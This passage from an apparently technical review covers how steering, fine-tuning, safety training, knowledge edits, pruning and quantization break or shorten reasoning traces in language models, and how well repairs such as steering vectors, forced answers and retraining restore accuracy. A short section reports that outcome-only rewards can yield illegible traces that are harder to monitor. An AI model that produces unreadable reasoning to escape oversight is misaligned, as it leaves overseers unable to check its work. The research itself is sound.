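The correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.302 in one model and 0.307 in the other. Squaring either figure shows that differences in coherence account for only about 9% of the variation in whether an answer was right. One reason is that a model can guess correctly on a multiple-choice question even when its text is incoherent. When steered to be "educational", the smaller model had a coherence of 1.7 and scored 24.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

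Missing answers may also explain part of the correlation. The evaluation counted a response as wrong if it had no marked final answer, and most responses without one were incoherent. In some of them, the model may have reasoned correctly and then failed to state the result, as pruned and quantized models sometimes do. The paper tested only one steering strength, so it can't show whether coherence or accuracy fails first as steering gets stronger.

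### What this implies for reasoning traces

None of these experiments measured how steering strength affects loops or unfinished traces in a reasoning model. Most used ordinary chat models. Qwen3.5-27B can write a reasoning trace, but Cao and colleagues turned reasoning off for fine-tuning and for their secure-code control. In the dose experiment, they capped responses to the harmful requests at 600 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues did steer reasoning models, but they did so to make pruned models stop.

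Steering that is safe for short answers may be too strong for reasoning, because small risks add up over a long trace. If 99% of a steered model's 200-token answers stay coherent and the risk per token is constant, 82% of its 4,000-token traces would stay coherent (0.99²⁰), but only 45% of its 16,000-token traces would (0.99⁸⁰). The real risk is probably not constant, but the decline that Herbster and colleagues observed over ten turns suggests that damage can build up over a long text.

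Reasoning models might recover more often, because they have learned to interrupt themselves with words such as "wait", but this habit may not be enough. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on artificial examples of self-correction. The fine-tuned model restarted more often under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. In a reasoning model, repeated failed restarts could use up the token budget, much as they do after heavy pruning.

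## How fine-tuning removes or shortens the reasoning trace

Fine-tuning a reasoning model on examples without reasoning can teach it to stop reasoning, a failure Twist and colleagues call reasoning-trace collapse. Unlike the reasoning collapse seen after unlearning, it removes the trace but leaves the text readable. The model answers quickly and often correctly, whereas a model stuck in a loop usually runs out of tokens and gets the question wrong. A test that scores only final answers may therefore even show an improvement after the trace disappears.

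### Training on chemistry answers

Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each example contained a short explanation and an answer, but no reasoning trace. They used LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α scales its size. Twist and colleagues set r to 16 and trained for three passes over the data, or about 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested the models with greedy decoding on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and the EvalPlus coding problems.

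The table shows accuracy and the share of valid reasoning traces before and after fine-tuning. A trace is valid if it is complete, not empty and separable from the answer. The results after fine-tuning are averages over two training runs.

| Model | Chemistry: valid traces | Chemistry: accuracy | GSM8K: valid traces | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% → 0% | 28.9% → 54.1% | 98.4% → 60.2% | 95.3% → 79.5% |
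| Nemotron-7B | 73.0% → 0% | 34.0% → 53.5% | 100% → 99.4% | 94.5% → 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.4% → 0.2% | 32.4% → 54.5% | 93.8% → 58.6% | 85.9% → 69.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6% → 59.2% | 23.8% → 19.9% | 99.6% → 44.9% | 96.5% → 41.4% |

Three of the models almost completely stopped reasoning about chemistry, while their accuracy on chemistry questions rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. Part of Qwen3-8B's gain came from finishing its responses, since many of its original traces were truncated. But its final accuracy exceeded the 39.6% it originally achieved when its traces were valid, so it must have learned something about the questions too.

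On GSM8K, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B got 98.4% of questions right when it wrote a valid trace, but it did so only 60.2% of the time. Another 21.7% of its traces were empty and 18.2% were truncated. The valid responses contribute about 59 points (0.602 × 98.4) to the overall accuracy of 79.5%. If the truncated responses contribute nothing, those with empty traces must contribute the other 20 points, so about 94% of them were right. Skipping the trace therefore lowered accuracy only slightly on these school problems, and nearly all the lost accuracy came from traces that the model started but never closed.

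When the fine-tuned model still produced a valid trace, the reasoning was usually correct. GPT-5-mini rated 94 of 100 valid GSM8K traces from before fine-tuning as correct, and 92 of 100 from after. However, the original model solved nearly every GSM8K problem, so these results don't show how well the fine-tuned model would reason about harder ones.

### Why the trace disappears

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on every token in the training examples. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When the examples contain an empty trace, one of those tokens is a closing tag right after the opening tag. If a reasoning model initially gives the closing tag a probability of 0.01% there, the loss on it is 9.2. Raising the probability to 99% cuts the loss to 0.01.

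This is easy to learn because the same token appears in the same place in every example, while the chemistry differs between examples. No part of the loss favors writing a trace. Qwen3-8B's rate of valid chemistry traces fell to about 10% by step 400, before the end of the first pass over the data, and to zero by step 700. If the examples leave out the tags, the model learns to start with the answer instead.

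After fine-tuning on one subject, a model may still write reasoning traces on others. After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B still wrote valid traces for 92.0% of the coding problems. When Twist and colleagues trained it on mathematics instead, its traces disappeared on GSM8K and chemistry but mostly survived on coding. Training on code did the most damage to traces on coding problems. An evaluator who checks for traces only on an unrelated subject may therefore miss the collapse.

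Twist and colleagues also compared learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, with one training run per model at each setting. At lower rates, the loss of traces was generally slower and less severe, but the models also learned less chemistry. Qwen3-8B's chemistry traces collapsed quickly at all three rates.

### How the format of the examples matters

When training examples contain no reasoning, developers can either include an empty trace in each one or leave out the thinking tags. Each model's own formatting software does one of these by default. Twist and colleagues tried both with every model and measured the share of valid traces after fine-tuning.

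| Model | Default | Chemistry: empty trace / no tags | GSM8K: empty trace / no tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Empty trace | 0% / 0% | 60.2% / 96.3% |
| Nemotron-7B | No tags | 0% / 0% | 99.8% / 99.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No tags | 70.9% / 0.2% | 100% / 58.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | No tags | 61.5% / 59.2% | 79.7% / 44.9% |

On GSM8K, no model preserved more traces with its default format than with the alternative, although the difference for Nemotron-7B was negligible.

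Counting valid traces does not capture all the damage from fine-tuning. When the Llama model's training data had empty traces, the model wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy still fell from 85.9% to 70.1%. When the training data had no tags, the model skipped the trace in 41.4% of its responses and scored almost the same, 69.9%. Fine-tuning must therefore have damaged its mathematical ability in some way other than removing the trace.

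Olmo-3-7B instead truncates its traces, mostly by running out of tokens on chemistry and by stopping early on GSM8K. The early stops may happen because Olmo's prompt already contains the opening tag, so the model can't skip the trace by leaving the tag out. If it has learned to write an explanation and an answer and then stop, it may do this inside the open trace, where the evaluation finds no separate answer. This would explain why the truncation rate on GSM8K was about 20% when the training examples included a closing tag, compared with 55% when they didn't.

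That explanation is untested and doesn't fit another result. Olmo truncated even more GSM8K traces, 78.1%, after training on examples that mostly had full traces with closing tags. Twist and colleagues suggest that the new training may interact badly with Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning, the last of three training stages that *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. Their experiments do not establish this either.

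### Loss masking and teacher-written traces

Loss masking keeps the empty trace in each training example but leaves its tokens out of the loss. The model still reads the empty trace as context, but training no longer makes it more likely to write one. Twist and colleagues tested one version that masks only the trace and another that also masks the prompt.

One experiment compared masking with teacher-written traces. The teacher, GPT-5-mini, received each question with its answer and wrote a short summary of the reasoning that leads from one to the other. It produced usable traces for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples. Each cell in the table gives the share of valid traces, then accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning uses each model's default format.

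| Model and test | Ordinary | Trace masked | Trace and prompt masked | Teacher traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0% / 54.1% | 81.4% / 42.8% | 83.0% / 45.1% | 99.2% / 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60.2% / 79.5% | 99.8% / 96.5% | 99.6% / 96.5% | 99.6% / 96.7% |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 0% / 53.5% | 75.4% / 44.3% | 82.0% / 50.0% | 97.9% / 44.7% |
| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 99.4% / 92.4% | 100% / 94.7% | 100% / 92.6% | 100% / 92.8% |
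| Distilled Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.2% / 54.5% | 61.7% / 41.8% | 53.7% / 38.9% | 98.2% / 55.3% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, GSM8K | 58.6% / 69.9% | 100% / 71.7% | 99.0% / 77.5% | 100% / 68.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 59.2% / 19.9% | 61.9% / 20.7% | 71.3% / 31.8% | 23.6% / 10.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 44.9% / 41.4% | 69.3% / 64.8% | 52.5% / 49.8% | 21.9% / 21.1% |

Masking preserved nearly all GSM8K traces in three of the models, and Qwen3-8B kept its original accuracy on GSM8K. But masking also made these models improve less on chemistry. One reason is that models that still reason can run out of tokens, which truncated 16–18% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry traces after masking. Another may be that the model learned to answer chemistry questions after an empty trace, but had to answer them after a long one in the test.

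Teacher traces preserved the most reasoning in the same three models but harmed Olmo-3-7B the most. They also did not prevent the Llama model from getting worse at mathematics, even though all its GSM8K traces were valid.

Training a model to imitate reasoning traces is not always best, even when the data contain them. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models to use software tools. Excluding the trace from the loss worked better than training on the whole response. After whole-response training, the 9-billion-parameter model completed fewer answers than the original model did with reasoning on.

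### When the trace remains but gets shorter

Fine-tuning can also shorten the trace without removing it. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that had no reasoning traces. The model's average response shrank from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens, and its accuracy on the medical task itself fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

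Self-distillation is a proposed alternative to ordinary fine-tuning. A copy of the model acts as the teacher, with an example answer in its prompt. The student writes a response without that answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. Because the teacher is the same model, it keeps much of the original reasoning style. Accuracy rose to 43.7%, with 4,180 tokens per response, but training took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

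Self-distillation can also cause the problem it is meant to prevent. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B mathematics problems with and without the solution in the prompt. Including the solution cut the average response from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and the average number of hesitation words, such as "wait" and "perhaps", from about 183 to about 9. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses, generated either with or without the solution in the prompt.

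| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Long responses, written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Short responses, written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

Every training response was correct, so the difference came from how the model had reached the answer. The short responses trained it to write as if it had already worked out the solution, even on new problems where it hadn't.

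Kim and colleagues tested whether hesitation itself matters by penalizing a model for using ten hesitation words, such as "wait" and "maybe", during reinforcement learning. Its responses became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with self-distillation. This is causal evidence that a reasoning model needs some hesitation to notice and correct its mistakes. Heavily quantized models, by contrast, hesitate too much and abandon correct answers.

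Short reasoning can be enough when the test questions closely resemble the training data. Kim and colleagues counted only six main types of problem in a chemistry set from the benchmark that Twist and colleagues used. This may be why models could improve on chemistry after they stopped reasoning.

Gains from self-distillation in one subject may not carry over to others. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry with self-distillation. Its chemistry accuracy rose from 41.3% to 77.7%, but its average accuracy in three other sciences and tool use fell by 16.6 percentage points. Reinforcement learning on the same chemistry questions raised chemistry accuracy to 68.9% and average accuracy in the other four areas by 1.6 points.

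### Safety fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, which can also weaken reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. The term comes from *Safety Tax*, in which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals.

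One study compared two sets of fine-tuning examples. In one, every trace consisted of the sentence "I should not answer this question!" In the other, the traces were long and considered each request in detail. The study's table also includes the ordinary model from which developers built s1.1-32B.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
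| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| After one-line traces | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| After long traces | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning on one-line traces lowered average reasoning accuracy by 30.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for long traces. The model trained on one-line traces did worse than the ordinary model on all three tests, so the fine-tuning more than undid the benefit of its reasoning training.

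The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trace length, because training on the long traces also left the model much less safe than training on the one-line traces did. The long traces may simply have been weaker safety training. Huang and colleagues scored only final answers, so it's unclear whether the model shortened its traces on mathematics or reasoned at length and made more mistakes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence on length from a study in which shorter traces gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

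Training on one-line traces does not always cause this damage. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on the same one-line examples. Rank-1 LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, but kept their accuracy on mathematics, science and coding close to the original.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the difference to the number of directions in which training changes the weights. In the 14-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning changed most layers in roughly 40 to 100 significant directions, although refusing harmful requests seems to need only one or a few. They argue the unnecessary changes interfere with weights the model uses for reasoning.

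LoRA did not preserve the chemistry traces in the experiment by Twist and colleagues. They used a higher rank than Xue and Mirzasoleiman, but the difference in test questions may matter more. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured reasoning on subjects far from the refusals in their training data, while the chemistry traces disappeared on the same kind of question that the models had trained on.

### Collapse after knowledge edits

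Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a model by altering its weights directly. ROME, a widely studied method, makes a rank-one change to a single weight matrix. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used it to add the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter to GPT-J, an older model that doesn't write reasoning traces. After this one edit, the model produced meaningless text and scored close to random guessing on three benchmarks.

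Most single edits are harmless, and the exceptions can be hard to guess from their content. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) tested three edits with ROME. Moving the capital of Germany to Paris or placing Sri Lanka south of Australia did no visible damage, but moving China to Antarctica made the model collapse. The known risk arises when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. For the China edit, the size of the weight change was about a thousand times outside its normal range. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) shows that a model damaged this way can repeat a single word endlessly.

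Yang and colleagues propose perplexity as a quick warning, because running full benchmarks after every edit would take too long. Perplexity is exp(−m), where m is the mean log-probability per token, the same quantity that Khan and colleagues' steering filter uses. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The evaluator computes it by feeding ordinary human text to the edited model under teacher forcing.

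To test the idea, Yang and colleagues made 23 edited versions of each of three models, with perplexities ranging from normal to around 50,000. Versions with higher perplexity generally scored lower on benchmarks. The number of sentences used to measure perplexity made little difference to this relationship, so they could use as few as 50 for quick checks.

Perplexity also revealed damage that was missed by a common test of edits, which checks whether unrelated facts have stayed the same. GPT-2-XL passed this test after an edit that changed the maker of a product from Apple to Microsoft, but its perplexity was 6,275. It scored 54.6% on a common-sense test with two options per question, barely better than guessing. Another edit failed the unrelated-facts test but left the model with a perplexity of 68 and a common-sense score of 70.8%.

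Reasoning models can also collapse after many edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell almost to zero after 100 successive edits with most methods, but fell less with AlphaEdit. *CRANE* (2026) reports that edits to reasoning models that handle images can destroy the format of the trace. This damage came from the same methods that changed the weights enough for a new fact to generalize.

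Whether a model collapses depends on how the edits change its weights. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) found that ROME had failed completely by the 25th edit in two older models. MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, showed no such failure in the one model tested with both methods. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that 10,000 edits still work when a method computes them as one batch, but the same number does much more damage when applied one after another.

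In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the damage to the dominant singular directions of the weight matrices, the directions in which a matrix amplifies its input most. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions as the models' general abilities declined. Protecting the directions preserved much of the models' ability through as many as 20,000 edits, which is evidence that the disruption contributes to the decline.

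Perplexity on ordinary text might not reveal a lost reasoning trace. A model that learned during fine-tuning to close its trace immediately could still be good at predicting web pages and books, because the change affects what it does at the start of a trace, which ordinary text never contains.

### Unreadable traces with correct answers

Reinforcement learning can make reasoning traces hard to follow even when the answers get no worse. The usual method rewards a reasoning model only for a correct final answer, so the model can earn the full reward with a confusing trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such rewards also don't ensure that a reader can check the trace or that the answer depends on it.

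In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) analyzed 90,000 traces from 12 reasoning models and found that the best-performing models had some of the least legible traces. Because the study compared different models, it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning made the traces harder to read.

Some reasoning models also switch languages partway through a trace. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* that this can affect performance, but that researchers disagree about its impact.

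Odd text is weak evidence of damage unless the model's answers also get worse. After unlearning with R²MU, models wrote strings of punctuation and gave no usable answer to questions about the forgotten authors. A model that mixes two languages but solves as many hard problems as it did before it was modified can still reason, though it may have become harder to monitor.

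## What repairs reveal about the cause

Repairs can show whether a failure signature causes a loss of accuracy or only occurs alongside it. If a pruned model stops looping and its accuracy returns without any change to its weights, it could still solve those problems. If it stops looping but its accuracy stays low, the pruning probably damaged something else too. In an example of the second outcome, a distilled Llama model fine-tuned with loss masking kept all its mathematics traces but still lost accuracy.

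Two other effects can look like a successful repair. Some repair methods also improve unmodified models, so a gain may have little to do with the damage. If a model samples its tokens, rerunning it on problems it failed solves some of them without any repair.

### How termination-guided steering works

Nguyen and colleagues developed termination-guided steering for pruned models that don't finish. It adds a vector to the model's activations that represents the difference between stopping and looping. They built one vector per model, in four steps:

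1. Have a pruned copy of the model continue correct traces from just after the answer, as in the earlier test of whether it could finish them. Each starting point is called a branch point. Sort the continuations into finished and unfinished ones.
2. At each layer, average each continuation's hidden states from the branch point to the position where the original trace ended. This cutoff keeps the long tail of a loop out of the average.
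3. At each branch point, subtract the mean for the unfinished continuations from the mean for the finished ones. Average these differences over all branch points.
4. Choose the layer whose direction best separates finished from unfinished continuations at branch points set aside for this purpose.

The direction at a layer is therefore:

r = (1/|B|) Σ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

B is the set of branch points. At each branch point, μ⁺ is the mean hidden state of the finished continuations and μ⁻ is the mean hidden state of the unfinished ones. Both groups continue the same text, so subtracting the means cancels most of what is specific to the problem.

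During generation, the software adds αv to the residual stream at the chosen layer at every token, where v is r rescaled to the length of a typical activation. The researchers chose α separately for each sparsity, using problems that were not in the benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they built the vector at 60% sparsity from 2,300 finished and 996 unfinished continuations, and added it at layer 20. They used α = 1.25 for the 60%-sparse copy, so the added vector was 1.25 times as long as a typical activation.

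One vector can work for a model at all sparsities because the directions are so similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.87 between copies of the 7B model. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between vectors built at 40%, 50% and 60% sparsity.

Varying α tests whether the direction affects stopping. The table shows the results for the 7B model at 60% sparsity on LiveCodeBench.

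| α | Finished | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| −1 | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| 0 | 34.2% | 14.7% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 53.7% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 57.9% | 16.3% |

The share of finished responses rose steadily with the steering strength α, which is causal evidence that the direction influences stopping. General damage from strong steering can't explain this, because steering equally hard the opposite way had the opposite effect. Accuracy stopped rising after α = 1, so the additional responses that finished at higher strengths were mostly wrong.

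### What steering restores

In their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues steered three pruned models at two sparsities each. Steering raised average accuracy across MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points. Across all six models they tested, the average gain was 3.7 points at 60% sparsity and 1.6 points without pruning, so part of the benefit is a general improvement rather than a repair of pruning damage.

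Steering also reduced hesitation. In the 7B model at 60% sparsity, paragraphs that began with words such as "wait" fell from 12.3 to 5.8 per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500, slightly below the unmodified model's 7.1.

Steering helped pruned models finish their responses but did not correct their reasoning. On MATH-500 at 60% sparsity, it turned 26% of the 1.5B model's unfinished responses into correct ones, 36% of the 7B model's and 44% of the 14B model's. Rerunning the unsteered models with a different random seed did this for 17%. Among responses that had finished with a wrong answer, 31.2% became correct with steering and 31.9% with a rerun.

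These figures look much better than the overall gain because sampling also turns correct responses into wrong ones. The 7B model had about 184 correct responses, 57 unfinished and 21 wrong on the 262 problems. With steering, about 21 of the unfinished responses and 10 of the wrong ones became correct, but the model lost about 21 correct ones. The net gain was 9 problems, or 3.5 percentage points.

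Most gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the standard deviation between runs was often 3 to 8 percentage points. To get a clearer result, the researchers sampled 16 responses per problem from two 7B models and pooled the results from four levels of pruning, including no pruning. The models gained 1.5 and 1.1 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.5 and 2.1 points on AIME. All but the 1.5-point gain on AIME were statistically significant, one of them narrowly (p = 0.046).

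### Blocking repetition and forcing an answer

Nguyen and colleagues compared steering with several other repairs. The table shows accuracy for two Qwen models at 60% sparsity.

| Repair | 7B: MATH-500 / AIME / code | 14B: MATH-500 / AIME / code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% / 22.5% / 14.7% | 67.6% / 26.7% / 37.6% |
| Blocking repeated n-grams | 69.3% / 22.5% / 14.7% | 71.6% / 25.0% / 33.9% |
| Forcing an answer | 75.0% / 22.5% / 16.3% | 70.8% / 27.5% / 38.9% |
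| Steering away from reflection | 71.4% / 16.7% / 18.4% | 71.0% / 24.2% / 42.9% |
| Termination-guided steering | 73.7% / 22.5% / 19.5% | 72.5% / 25.8% / 42.9% |
| Masked low-rank retraining | 74.8% / 26.7% / 33.4% | 79.0% / 24.2% / 51.8% |
| *Unmodified model* | *85.1% / 42.5% / 59.2%* | *88.4% / 54.2% / 73.2%* |

N-gram blocking assigns zero probability to any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text. With n = 32, it raised the share of AIME responses that the 14B model finished from 39.2% to 70.0%, but accuracy fell from 26.7% to 25.0%. Removing exact repetition was not enough to restore accuracy.

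This result doesn't prove that the ability was gone, because blocking also removes useful repetition. Even in the unmodified 14B model, blocking lowered accuracy on code from 73.2% to 56.8% with n = 32 and to 19.5% with n = 8.

Forcing an answer means adding the closing thinking tag and a prompt such as "Answer:" after a set number of tokens, so that the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. On MATH-500, with a cutoff of 8,192 tokens, this raised the 7B model's accuracy from 70.2% to 75.0% at 60% sparsity and from 21.9% to 43.3% at 70%. Counting unfinished traces as correct if they already stated the right answer had predicted nearly the same accuracies, 75.2% and 43.7%, which suggests that the model could still use those answers once it was made to stop.

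The right cutoff depends on the problem. On AIME, forcing the unmodified 14B model to answer after 4,096 tokens lowered its accuracy from 54.2% to 25.0%, while a cutoff of 16,384 did not lower it. An evaluator can choose a suitable cutoff for a benchmark, but a developer rarely knows how hard a user's question will be.

Getting a model to finish more responses can also make it less accurate. SEAL, an older steering method, pushes activations away from reflection in general. In the 7B model at 60% sparsity, it raised the share of finished AIME responses from 43.3% to 60.8% but lowered accuracy from 22.5% to 16.7%. With termination-guided steering, the model finished fewer responses than with SEAL (54.2%), but accuracy stayed at 22.5%.

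### Trying again after a loop

The simplest repair is to stop a response when it starts to loop and sample a new one. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, tested this on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and uses only a few for each token. Jha removed three-quarters of the experts from Ornith-1.5-122B. On 120 coding problems, the pruned model ran out of tokens in a loop 44 times. The unpruned model, with the same 2-bit weights, never did, so the loops came from pruning rather than quantization.

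With a mild penalty on repeated tokens, the pruned model solved 89 of 130 new problems on the first attempt. Allowing up to two more attempts when a response looped or hit the limit raised this to 104. The weights did not change, so the model was already able to solve at least 15 of the problems it first failed to finish.

Jha also tried a direct edit to the weights, which Claude Opus 5.5 designed to suppress the loops. With the edit, the model solved 81 problems instead of 71 on the set used to develop it, but only 68 instead of 74 on 124 other problems. A repair can therefore look effective just because it was tested on the problems used to develop it.

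### Retraining the weights that remain

Masked low-rank retraining is LoRA with one restriction, which is that pruned weights must stay at zero:

W′ = Ŵ + s(BA ⊙ M)

Here Ŵ is the pruned matrix, BA is the trained correction, s sets its scale, and M has a 1 for each remaining weight and a 0 for each pruned one. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying corresponding entries. Nguyen and colleagues used a rank of 64 and trained for one pass over correct mathematics traces.

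At 50% sparsity, retraining did no better than steering. At 60%, retraining raised accuracy on code from 14.7% to 33.4% in the 7B model and from 37.6% to 51.8% in the 14B model. At 70%, it raised the 14B model's accuracy on code from zero to 17.9%, while steering left it at zero.

The training traces all came from the unmodified 14B model, so the 7B model may have learned from a stronger teacher and not just recovered what it had lost. The 14B result is easier to interpret because that model was trained on traces from its own original version.

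Nguyen and colleagues conclude that heavy pruning destroys some abilities and that only changing the weights can restore them. But part of the improvement from retraining came from the model finishing more of its responses. The 14B model finished 46.6% of its code responses before retraining and 65.0% after it. About 80% of the finished responses were correct before and after retraining, and in the unmodified model. Retraining may have repaired a failure to stop that steering could only partly correct, although responses to easier problems are also more likely to finish.

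Jha's trained repair gives mixed evidence about the cause. It restored two experts per layer and added low-rank corrections that brought each layer's output closer to the original model's. Both versions of each model could try again after a loop.

| Model, 130 coding problems | Correct | Finished but wrong | Still looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith-1.5-122B | 104 → 116 | 16 → 8 | 9 → 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 63 → 109 | 40 → 10 | 26 → 9 |
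| Laguna-S-2.1 | 36 → 57 | 39 → 49 | 55 → 24 |

In the first two models, the repair removed more wrong answers than loops, so pruning had damaged more than their ability to stop. In Laguna, 31 fewer problems ended in a loop after the repair, but only 21 more ended in a correct answer, and 10 more ended in a wrong one. The model probably could no longer solve some of the problems it had looped on.

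### Penalizing hesitation words in quantized models

Quantized models often find the right answer and then reconsider it. Lotfi and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the logits of 50 tokens such as "wait", "but" and "maybe". *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) had earlier proposed banning such words almost completely. A penalty is gentler because the model can still hesitate when "wait" is very likely to begin with. At Lotfi and colleagues' temperature of 0.6, λ = 1 lowers a 50% probability of "wait" to about 16%, but a 99% probability only to 95%.

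On average across six quantized versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each of the eight strengths tested made the traces 12–23% shorter and kept accuracy the same or slightly improved it. The 3-bit AWQ version benefited most, with accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 47.0% to 61.2%. Its errors from abandoning a correct answer fell from 139 to 58, while its other errors rose from 126 to 136.

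The penalty also helped unquantized models. The table compares average accuracy on five benchmarks without and with the penalty, using the best strength in each case.

| Model | Unmodified | 3-bit AWQ | Gap between them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.5% → 50.7% | 29.0% → 35.2% | 19.5 → 15.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 63.5% → 66.7% | 57.3% → 57.5% | 6.2 → 9.2 |
| Llama 8B | 61.3% → 62.1% | 46.8% → 47.6% | 14.5 → 14.5 |
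| Qwen 14B | 70.7% → 74.1% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 4.0 → 6.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% → 80.7% | 72.9% → 73.7% | 6.1 → 7.0 |

The gap narrowed only in the smallest model. In the others, the penalty shortened reasoning in general but did not undo the damage from quantization.

Even these small gains are probably overstated, because Lotfi and colleagues picked the best of the eight strengths after seeing the test results. The standard deviation of accuracy across strengths was typically about 1.5 percentage points. If that variation were pure chance, the best of eight results would still be about 2 points above the average.

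To check whether the choice of tokens mattered, Lotfi and colleagues penalized other sets of 50. Penalizing random tokens had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because the list included words like "goalie" and "preseason" that hardly ever occur in mathematics. Penalizing the tokens on which the quantized and original models agreed most made traces up to 41% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. They take this as evidence that those tokens don't cause the damage. But this list included the closing thinking tag, the end-of-sequence token and "boxed", which models use to present an answer. Penalizing these would make almost any model slower to finish.

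A test in the opposite direction shows more convincingly that the hesitation words affect how long the model reasons. Making them more likely lengthened traces by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34 points, while making random tokens more likely changed little.

Removing hesitation may reduce accuracy only slightly because much of the hesitation comes after the model has found its answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the answer becomes probable, and can change the reasoning, from one that comes later and usually starts a check. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found a similar effect in an undamaged reasoning model, where removing internal features linked to hesitation roughly halved response length and preserved accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The similar penalty during reinforcement learning did lower accuracy.

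### How much of the loss comes back

After mild pruning, a repair that doesn't change the weights can recover much of a small loss. At 50% sparsity, the 14B Qwen model lost 6.0 percentage points on MATH-500, and termination-guided steering recovered 3.9 of them. At 60% sparsity, steering recovered about a quarter of the loss on MATH-500 in both the 7B and 14B models, but only 11% and 15% of the loss on code. Retraining recovered about 40% of the loss on code in both models.

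In Laguna, Jha's trained repair recovered 25% of the performance lost to pruning (95% confidence interval 11% to 38%). The repaired model solved 57 of the 130 problems, compared with 119 for the unpruned model.

The clearest case of lost ability is AIME at 60% sparsity. Pruning lowered the 14B model's score by 27.5 points, and no repair restored more than one point. Forcing an answer can help only if the trace already contains most of the solution, so its failure suggests that few of these traces did. Retraining made the model finish more often but did not make it more accurate. A better repair might still recover some of the loss, but these experiments give no evidence that the pruned model could solve those problems if it stopped in time.

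## Failure signatures as cheap detectors of over-intervention

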